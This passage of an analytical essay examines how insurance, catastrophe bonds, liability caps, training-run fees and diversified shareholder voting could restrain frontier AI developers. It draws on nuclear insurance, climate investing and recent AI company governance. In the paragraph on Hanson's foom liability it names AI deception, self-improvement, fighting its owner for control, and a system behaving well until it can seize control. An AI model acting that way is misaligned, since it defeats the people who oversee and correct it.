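Trout accepts part of this argument. Cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduces what the insurer pays but leaves the security weakness in place. Trout proposes that the law require disclosure and make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that preventing harm becomes the cheapest way to prevent claims. Workers' compensation offers some encouragement, because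 after American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

The two sides disagree less about catastrophes than this suggests. An insurer can impose conditions only on a customer who needs the policy, and a company worth more than $1 trillion doesn't need $300 million of cover. It can pay small claims itself, or set up a subsidiary to insure it, as Google and Microsoft do. Insurers may have real influence over the hospitals and banks that use AI agents. GovAI thinks cover worth billions is possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates. But insurers would probably have influence over frontier developers only if insurance were compulsory.

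### How America insures nuclear power

The United States has required such insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress last extended the act in 2024, until the end of 2065. For a large commercial reactor, the money to compensate the public comes in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
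| Charges after an accident | The operators of all 95 or so reactors | Up to $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No fixed amount |

If a reactor accident did $10 billion of damage, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million. Operators would owe the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million for every reactor in the country, including those with perfect safety records. They would pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, so the payments would take a little over four years. In a serious accident, operators also give up many of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

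The second layer gives every operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, which supported the peer inspections that began after Three Mile Island. But it is better at compensating victims than at penalizing the operator at fault, which pays the same $100 million per reactor as every other operator and is punished financially mainly by losing its own plant.

Trout also credits the insurers with good judgment. In the 1970s, with very little data, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. The estimate in the government's latest study was one per 20,000 years, and Trout considers the insurers' figure far closer to the truth. This is evidence that people with money at stake can price a danger before it has a long record, although reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

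Some of Allen's proposals, including a government backstop that would operate in stages, borrow from the Price-Anderson scheme. Under Price-Anderson, the government at first promised up to $500 million above the private insurance, and by the early 1980s the charges on operators had replaced that promise.

### When a cap becomes a subsidy

One model of an attack on nuclear power plants put total losses above $240 billion. The two layers together would pay about $16 billion, or about 7 percent of that. Operators owe nothing beyond the cap, so they don't pay for the risk of a larger accident.

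Economists regard the cap on nuclear operators' accident liability as a subsidy but disagree about its size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that estimate to $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at only $600,000 in 2008. The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest, mainly because the cap's value depends on very rare accidents.

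A similar cap could do more damage in AI. In the earlier example, a company worth $1.5 trillion ran a 1 percent risk of a $5 trillion disaster, which gave its owners an expected loss of $15 billion. If Congress capped the company's payments at $50 billion, the expected loss would fall to $500 million. The owners, who had already refused a $20 billion precaution, would then refuse even a $1 billion one.

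Supporters of a cap can reply that victims would get money quickly and without proving fault, and that the company could never have paid $5 trillion anyway. A small developer that had to buy $50 billion of cover might be safer than an uninsured one that would simply go bankrupt after a disaster. But for the largest companies, the cap would mostly protect shareholders, who could otherwise lose far more.

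### A fee for every training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, tries to keep the nuclear scheme's government guarantee while correcting how it was priced. The government charged each nuclear plant a fee based on its maximum power output, so careful and careless operators with identical reactors paid the same amount. Operators could reduce the fee only by building smaller plants.

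Under Trout's plan, any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each training run. The plan measures size by computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. A government agency would estimate the cost of different disasters. To estimate their likelihood, it would regularly survey independent experts and the developers.

Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would pay people for their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of experts say that a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted that only 25 percent would say so. That answer earns log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47 points.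 The opposite answer loses about 0.22 points, because 60 percent gave it and the group predicted that 75 percent would.

People do better by answering honestly because they tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group expects, so they will see the honest answer as the most likely to win points. This works only if most other people also answer honestly.

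Payments for good answers might be tiny compared with the fee. If the survey gave a 0.1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the fee would be $5 billion, and at 1 percent it would be $50 billion. Trout therefore suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, relying mostly on outside experts, and fining developers that collude. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Surveying a large majority of independent experts would limit the effect of such exaggeration, provided the industry didn't employ most of them.

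The fees would help pay for safety research. When developers contribute to a project, the government would raise the total to the square of the sum of the square roots of their contributions. Four developers giving $1 million each would result in a total of $16 million, while one developer giving $4 million would get no extra money. The formula favors research that many companies find useful.

Trout prefers this scheme to Weil's punitive damages, partly because it can collect money without a smaller accident and a jury verdict. It also avoids the subsidy problem if the fee reflects the full harm. But the plan depends on the survey, and experts' honest answers can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

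### Bonds that lose money in a disaster

Investors could provide the money instead. In a catastrophe bond, they put cash into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. A company that wants protection pays them a yearly fee. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the cash goes toward the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Insurers have used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. Because the money for victims is already in the account, it is available even if the company goes bankrupt.

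AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers. For a $1 billion bond with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything, the average loss is $20 million a year. Nobody would buy the bond for a $20 million fee, because that leaves no reward for taking the risk. Buyers of existing catastrophe bonds have typically wanted an extra two to five times the expected loss. The article assumes four to six times for AI, since the risk is new and hard to model:

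yearly fee = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The developer would pay between $100 million and $140 million a year for protection worth $20 million on average. The price is high partly because an AI disaster would probably make technology shares crash just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane in Florida has little effect on those shares. An investor could offset this risk by betting against technology shares, at a further cost.

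The high markup also makes the fee hard to interpret. A fee of 12 percent could come from investors who think the chance of disaster is 2 percent and strongly dislike uncertainty, or from investors who mind uncertainty less but think the chance is 6 percent. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers for the bonds would signal unexpectedly high risk, but it could equally mean that investors found the contract confusing.

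To encourage safety, each developer's fee would rise or fall with a score from independent auditors. On a $1 billion bond, a 14 percent fee would cost $40 million a year more than a 10 percent fee, which is small compared with the billions Anthropic spends on computing. The audits might matter more than the fee, because they would give outsiders information that developers now keep private.

### Deciding when the bond pays

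Every catastrophe bond needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. Jamaica's $150 million bond, for example, would pay out if a hurricane's air pressure fell low enough in certain places. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in 2024, but its pressure didn't meet the threshold, so Jamaica received nothing. Hurricane Melissa met it in 2025, and the bond paid in full.

Air pressure, the trigger for some hurricane bonds, is easy to measure. An AI bond could also use a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more computing power than its developer allowed, but that might happen without harming anyone, and a terrible misuse of AI might never involve it. The trigger could instead be a court award, which would match the actual harm more closely but might take ten years. Or the bond could pay out when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a certain total, which avoids arguments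 about which company was responsible but makes careful developers pay for careless ones. AI Frontiers predicts a mixture of triggers, such as a technical failure that freezes the money until a court confirms who is liable.

Even a trigger based on total losses leaves room for dispute. If criminals used a model to plan a cyberattack but wrote most of the code themselves, investors would have a large financial incentive to argue that AI didn't cause the losses.

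A related proposal, AI risk bonds, would let each developer write its own trigger and rely on investors to demand higher yields for bad ones. Investors would do so for a vague trigger, because it might cost them money unexpectedly. However, they would welcome a trigger so narrow that it was almost never met, and the developer would pay a lower yield. Potential victims would object, but they don't buy the bonds. A regulator would therefore need to approve the triggers.

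The available money is also very small compared with the harm an AI disaster could cause. AI Frontiers estimates that if five large developers each spent $10 million a year on fees, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds.

| Source of money | Approximate size | Share of a $5 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.006% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $500 million | 0.01% |
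| AI catastrophe bonds after several years of growth | $5 billion | 0.1% |
| Price-Anderson layers | $16 billion | 0.3% |
| All catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025 | $60 billion | 1.2% |

These bonds could compensate victims of a disaster whose damages the developer could have afforded to pay anyway. They could be very useful for a small developer with few assets, but they can't make much difference in a pandemic.

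### Estimating losses that have never happened

Every scheme so far needs someone to estimate the chance and cost of a disaster without past examples. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to do this. They begin with a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The total loss up to time t, X(t), is the sum of the costs Z of the N(t) disasters that have happened by then. A car insurer can estimate the number and cost of accidents from past claims. An insurer covering frontier AI can't even list all the possible disasters, because nobody has thought of some of them.

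Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed stories about new disasters, which moves them from the third group to the second. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. Keeping the teams separate matters because people who have just written a vivid story may overestimate how likely it is.

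Suppose small AI incidents cost $500 million a year. An analyst who looked only at past losses would expect the same amount in future years. Scenario writers then describe a cyberattack that would cost $200 billion and a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion, and underwriters give them annual chances of 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent. The cyberattack adds $1 billion to the average yearly loss and the pandemic adds $5 billion, so the estimate rises to $6.5 billion, 13 times the original. If the underwriters thought the pandemic was a hundred times less likely, it would add only $50 million, so this method can reduce concern about a disaster as well as increase it.

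Part of this process already exists for terrorism. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a program to share the largest losses with them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, explain that the US Treasury now sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack each year and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

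The terrorism exercise is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of something they have never seen. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate its likelihood, because the Treasury describes the attack and asks about the resulting losses. For AI, the likelihood is more disputed than the cost. If two experts agree that a pandemic would cost $5 trillion, but one puts its annual chance at 0.01 percent and the other at 1 percent, premiums based on their estimates will differ by a factor of 100. An AI version of the exercise would still be cheap enough to try, and its scenarios might reveal precautions worth taking at either probability.

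### Paying for extinction in advance

Insurance normally pays after a loss, so it can't compensate anyone for a disaster that kills everyone. In 2023 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about extinction from AI, described an alternative called apocalypse insurance. Companies that put everyone's lives at risk would pay people for that risk in advance. Soares presented this more as a principle than a finished policy. He argued that even a strict libertarian should object when a company gambles with other people's lives and couldn't compensate them if it lost.

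The bill depends almost entirely on the chance of extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The typical AI expert gave it 3 percent. Suppose the world is worth $2,000 trillion, which is less than 20 years of its economic output and leaves out the value of the lives lost. Payments spread over 75 years would then come to about $100 billion a year ($12 per person) using the superforecasters' estimate, or $800 billion a year (nearly $100 per person) using the experts'.

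Many people would accept $12 for a risk they already face without compensation. Others would refuse any amount, and if each of them had a veto, no company could train a model. Developers would also ask for credit for the diseases their models might cure, and that credit could reduce their calculated bill to zero.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different charge in 2023, called foom liability. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson would make developers pay extra when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that resembles the start of such a takeover:

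damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with F greater than 1. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, out of eight that include self-improvement, deliberate deception, and fighting the owner for control. If M is zero and F is 3, an accident that does $10 million of harm leads to $10 million in damages with no warning signs, $270 million with three, and about $66 billion with all eight. An insurer covering these damages would want to charge more for a model that deceived its testers, so the developer would pay higher premiums before any accident. Like Weil's proposal, this does little about a system that behaves perfectly until it can win control.

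Private companies can't set the premium for extinction itself. An insurer that promised $1,000 trillion after human extinction would never have to pay a claim, so it wouldn't lose money by charging too little, and competition would push the price to almost nothing. A government would have to set the price instead, which makes it a tax, and every developer would lobby for a lower one.

The choice of probability could decide whether frontier AI development continued. Using Jones's value for American lives, a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify a charge of $34 trillion, which no company could pay. If the risk were one in ten million, the charge would be $340 million, which a large developer would hardly notice.

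## Could large diversified shareholders restrain AI companies?

An index fund holds shares in nearly every large listed company, including those that cause harm and those that suffer it. If one developer's AI system crippled banks, airlines and retailers, the fund would lose money on all of them. Its investors could therefore gain from restraining the developer, even if that reduced the developer's profits. Lawyers and economists developed this theory, called universal ownership or portfolio primacy, mainly with climate change in mind.

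*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) estimates whether BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, would gain by forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent. If each company's shares fell by 20 percent as a result, BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion. Condon used a standard model of the climate and the economy to estimate the damage the cuts would prevent over a century, discounted at 7 percent a year. The funds' portion of that benefit came to $9.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon acknowledges that the real trade-off is more complicated.

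Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that a diversified fund should use its votes to make market-wide shocks less likely, because diversification protects it against trouble at one company but not against shocks that hit the whole market. Gordon suggests climate change, financial instability and social instability as targets. A large AI disaster would also be a market-wide shock.

### The calculation for an AI disaster

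Suppose all listed shares are worth $100 trillion and a fund owns 5 percent of every company. One of them is the $1.5 trillion AI company from the earlier examples. It runs a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it and destroy 10 percent of the total value of all shares, including its own. A $20 billion precaution would remove the risk.

Investors who own only the AI company would refuse the precaution, because it saves them $15 billion on average. The fund would bear 5 percent of the cost, or $1 billion, and avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. It should vote for the precaution. The size of the fund doesn't matter as long as it owns the same fraction of every company. Restraint pays when

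C < p × L × M

where C is the cost to the AI company, p is the chance of disaster that the restraint removes, L is the fraction of share values the disaster would destroy, and M is the value of all shares.

| Disaster with a 1% chance | Most that owners of the AI company alone would pay to prevent it | Most that owners of every company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 10% of all share values | $15 billion | $100 billion |
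| Extinction | $15 billion | $1 trillion |

Voting also avoids the problem that makes betting on extinction pointless, which is that a short seller needs somebody to pay up afterwards. A shareholder who votes for a precaution benefits by staying alive. In the earlier supermarket example, a dangerous project raised the AI company's share price from $100 to $109 and lowered the supermarket's from $100 to $91. Somebody with one AI share and nine supermarket shares would gain $9 and lose $81, a net loss of $72, and so would want to stop the project.

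Even this owner would count only a small part of the harm. In the example, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $1 trillion to shareholders, but $34 trillion if American lives alone are counted at the value US agencies place on a life. In a smaller disaster, one million American deaths would be a $10 trillion loss on the same basis, as much as the whole fall in share prices. The fund would count those deaths only if they reduced company profits.

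Share prices can also recover while a disaster is still killing people. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in early 2020 as COVID spread, but it set a new record by August and finished the year 16 percent higher. A fund that expected an engineered pandemic to follow the same pattern would see little reason to pay to prevent it.

Diversified shareholders' stock portfolios also exclude wealth outside the stock market, such as homes, family businesses and most people's future wages. Tallarita (2023) makes this objection about climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, noting that index funds hold large companies, which can adapt to a hotter world more easily than small farmers can. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people but supply only 8 percent of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

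Tallarita also objects that investors discount the future too heavily. A fund that owned 1 percent of the economy would pay at most $55 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100 if it used the stock market's usual discount rate of 7 percent. At the 2 to 3 percent that many experts recommend for society, it would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion. The choice of rate matters less for an AI disaster in the next few years, because a dollar due in five years is worth 71 cents today at 7 percent and 91 cents at 2 percent. But the objection is strong for extinction, where most of the loss may fall on people who would have lived centuries from now.

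### Restraint is expensive when AI is so much of the market

In Condon's example, BlackRock's stakes in the two oil companies were worth about $31.5 billion, a tiny part of the money it managed. A diversified shareholder would find it much harder to restrain AI companies at little cost to its portfolio, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom alone made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025.

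Suppose AI developers and their suppliers account for $30 trillion of the $100 trillion market. Postponing all their profits by three months would cost shareholders about $700 billion if they require a 10 percent annual return. A diversified owner would break even if the delay lowered the probability of the disaster by 7 percentage points. Postponing only the $1.5 trillion company's profits would cost $35 billion, so the delay would need to lower the probability by just 0.35 percentage points, but the company's rivals would continue their work.

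Those cost estimates are probably too high, because companies would keep earning money from their existing products. Gains elsewhere in the same portfolio would also offset some of the losses. When industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, chipmakers fell but Microsoft and Alphabet rose, and the S&P 500 lost only 0.48 percent that day. Even if the slowdown caused that entire loss, a diversified owner should accept it to remove a 5 percent chance of the disaster. The difficulty is that owners would see the loss immediately but could never observe the disaster they had prevented.

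One clear advantage of owning several rivals is that the shareholder bears the losses one company imposes on another. In the earlier race between two AI companies, one company's owners gained $370 billion on average by skipping precautions, while the other's lost $400 billion. For someone who owned both equally, these add up to a $30 billion loss, so they would want both companies to be careful.

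This argument fails if a third company is outside the portfolio. Kahan and Rock (2023) warn that competitors' responses may cancel the benefits of restraint, leaving diversified investors with only the losses. In Condon's example, BlackRock would lose money if other oil producers replaced more than about 35 percent of the avoided emissions. For AI, the replacement could come from OpenAI, Moonshot or DeepSeek, none of which had listed shares by early December 2026.

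Coordination also carries legal risk. Climate Action 100+, a campaign to press companies on emissions, had signed up 360 investors controlling $34 trillion by 2019. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production and raise prices. Investors who told several AI developers to release fewer models could face a similar accusation, and it might be partly true, because the owners of rival companies benefit financially from higher prices as well as from fewer disasters.

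### The people who cast the votes

Ordinary savers own most of the money in index funds, but fund managers usually vote the shares. A manager that charges 0.05 percent a year earns an extra $2.5 million in annual fees if it saves its clients $5 billion. Tallarita (2021) explains that these managers spend little on supervising companies because they compete on low fees, and that any benefit from their supervision also goes to competitors' clients.

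An asset manager may run both a fund that holds the whole market and one that holds only technology companies. A costly precaution by an AI company could benefit the first fund's investors and hurt the second's, and the manager owes a duty to both. *Fiduciary Deadlock* (Tallarita, 2023) argues that such conflicting duties, together with the duties of a company's own managers, make it harder to restrain the company for the sake of the wider portfolio.

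Kahan and Rock argue that American corporate law focuses on the individual company, so directors can't easily sacrifice its value to benefit shareholders' other investments. Gordon (2023) replied that courts already let directors accommodate controlling shareholders, and asked why they couldn't accommodate fully diversified investors too. The legal obstacle is smaller at Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh harm to outsiders against profit.

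### Selling the shares

An investor who dislikes what an AI company is doing can sell its shares, but someone else has to buy them. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the discount those buyers would need. Their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), puts the increase in the targeted companies' cost of capital at 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. At that rate, the price of a share that pays $10 a year would fall from $100 to $99.96.

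The effect is so small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock market wealth, and the shares they avoid behave much like the shares they keep, so other investors need little incentive to swap one for the other. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports that, in an earlier version of the research, even a trade group's much higher count of such investors produced an effect of only 8 basis points, which would lower the $100 share to about $99.20.

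Some studies of actual returns suggest a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with worse environmental, social and governance scores had higher expected returns. A score one standard deviation lower went with an extra 0.13 percentage points a month, or about 1.6 points a year. If the whole difference arose because investors avoided these companies, the $100 share would fall to about $87. But badly rated companies may also be riskier in ordinary ways, and the higher return could compensate investors for that risk.

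Selling shares might hurt a specialist AI developer more than a typical oil company, because its shares have fewer close substitutes. But a very large number of investors would have to sell before the pressure could change a safety decision, and each seller would give up a vote.

### When voting works better

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting in a model where some investors care about the harm companies do to others. If a majority care even slightly, voting leads to the best outcome for society. Selling achieves this only if everybody cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally achieves the best outcome.

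A little concern for strangers can be enough to make a small shareholder vote for a precaution that loses money. The $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example has a 1 percent risk of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. The $20 billion precaution saves its owners $15 billion on average, so it costs them $5 billion overall, and it spares everyone else $35 billion of expected harm. An investor with $15,000 of shares would bear $50 of that cost. The investor's vote matters only if it decides the result, and in that case the choice is between losing $50 and imposing $35 billion of expected harm on strangers. Nearly any investor who gave strangers some weight would accept the $50 loss.

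One investor selling its shares would not restrain an AI company. The investor might give up a good return, and the company would carry on with a new shareholder who cared less about the risk. Small shareholders could vote instead, but they know that their votes will almost never decide the outcome, so they have little reason to study a technical safety proposal before voting.

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) argues that managers should consider shareholders' moral preferences when a company can't easily separate its harmful effects from its production. Shareholders who donate their dividends can help the poor as effectively as a company can, but they can't use dividends to undo a pandemic that an AI company might have prevented by testing a model properly. Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on company policy and asset managers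 to follow their investors' preferences. BlackRock and Vanguard have taken a step in that direction by letting some clients choose how to vote.

### The campaign at ExxonMobil

In 2021, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won the most famous victory for shareholder voting on climate change. It owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four directors and won three of the twelve board seats. It succeeded because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported some of its candidates. According to illuminem, Gordon wants diversified investors to back such campaigns.

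The campaign changed some of Exxon's plans. Within a year, the company had raised its planned spending on lower-emission projects from $3 billion to $15 billion, over a slightly longer period, and had set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal excluded the far larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. Exxon also kept increasing its oil and gas output, from 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, and agreed in 2023 to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

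In January 2024 Exxon sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to block a shareholder vote on their proposal for faster emissions cuts. The investors withdrew the proposal. Some large pension funds opposed Exxon's directors in protest, but shareholders re-elected every director.

Engine No. 1 had argued that Exxon was wasting its own shareholders' money, and the company had just lost $22 billion in a year, so even an investor who owned only Exxon had a reason to vote for the new directors. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that large funds will sacrifice one company's profits to protect the other companies they own, though it is good evidence that a tiny fund can win when large funds agree with it. A similar campaign at an AI developer would probably have to show that carelessness hurt the developer itself.

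### How shareholders have voted on AI

Arjuna Capital also gave shareholders an early vote on AI by asking Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of false information from generative AI. These proposals concerned a much smaller danger than a catastrophe, but the companies have different voting rules, so the results show how much founders' extra votes matter. Microsoft gives every share one vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51 percent of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent at Meta. The last column assumes that the founders voted against the proposal and that every other shareholder voted.

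| Company and date of vote | Votes in favor | Founders' votes | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | 21% | No special votes | 21% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | 18% | 51% | 36% |
| Meta, May 2024 | 17% | 61% | 43% |

Support among outside shareholders was stronger at Alphabet and Meta than at Microsoft, although the founders' special shares make Alphabet and Meta look like the companies where shareholders cared least. If some outside shareholders there didn't vote, support among those who did was even higher. At Amazon, which has no special class of founders' shares, a 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI won only about 10 percent of the vote. Condon reports that 18 proposals in 2017 asking energy companies to study a two-degree limit on warming averaged 41 percent, and three passed.

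In 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that Norway's national wealth fund supported them. This is close to what Gordon recommends, because the fund owns shares in thousands of companies. But Page and Brin can together defeat any proposal, even if every other shareholder supports it.

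Average support for shareholder proposals across all subjects rose to 27.9 percent that year, while the number of proposals kept falling, according to Randall (2026), *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*. Most votes on such proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority, though directors who do so may face opposition at the next election.

The latest proposals show that outside shareholders don't necessarily want more caution. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but the proposals it describes at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle concern returns on AI spending. At Amazon, SOC Investment Group (2026) wants to know how much revenue the company needs to match its performance over the past ten years. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42 billion over the previous twelve months.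 This pressure could slow the AI race by discouraging investment in data centers, or speed it up by pushing managers to earn money faster from existing ones.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to make any proposal. The Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which makes companies put qualifying proposals to a vote, according to *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026). Microsoft has agreed in a settlement to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027. At other companies, investors might have to spend millions of dollars nominating their own directors, as Engine No. 1 did.

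### Who controls the newest listed developers

Diversified investors have the least power at the companies they might most want to restrain. Dharmapala and Khanna (2023) point out in *Controlling Externalities* that most companies around the world have a controlling shareholder, and that the theory of universal ownership has to account for this. A founder whose fortune is mostly in one company doesn't share an index fund's interest in protecting the rest of the market. Elon Musk, for example, held most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, long before SpaceX went public.

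Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders control 50.1 percent of most votes through a special share held by a company called Founder LLC, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If every other shareholder voted for a safety proposal that the founders opposed, it would get 49.9 percent and fail.

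凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the founders can elect only three directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, elects a majority. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. Lichtenberg adds that they may not directly own Anthropic stock. If the founders can't agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares.

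Popular AI (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster profits, but also concentrates power in a small group. Anthropic's directors can delay a model without fearing that shareholders will replace them. But if the founders and the trust took a reckless risk, outside shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't stop it.

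The protection seems worth more than the lost discipline as long as outside investors mainly want growth. The founders would also need only a little concern for strangers to choose safety. In the earlier example, a founder with $19 billion of shares in the $1.5 trillion company would bear about $63 million of the precaution's cost. To accept that loss and spare others $35 billion of expected harm, the founder would need to value each dollar of harm to others at only about a fifth of a cent. But the structure works only if the founders recognize the danger, and no outside investor can overrule them if they don't.

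Founders' incentives may also change. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity while keeping their votes. A founder who kept $3.8 billion of a $19 billion holding would gain less from racing and lose less if the company collapsed. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days.

Investors without votes can still influence a company. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares around the time of the listing and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Both also supply Anthropic with computing, so they have reason to want it to keep expanding. Employees also own a great deal of stock, and they have a formal role in one of the checks on the trust. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated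 seat and put the decision to an employee vote.

OpenAI's history shows how much influence employees can have. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had full legal control and no fiduciary duty to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days he returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.
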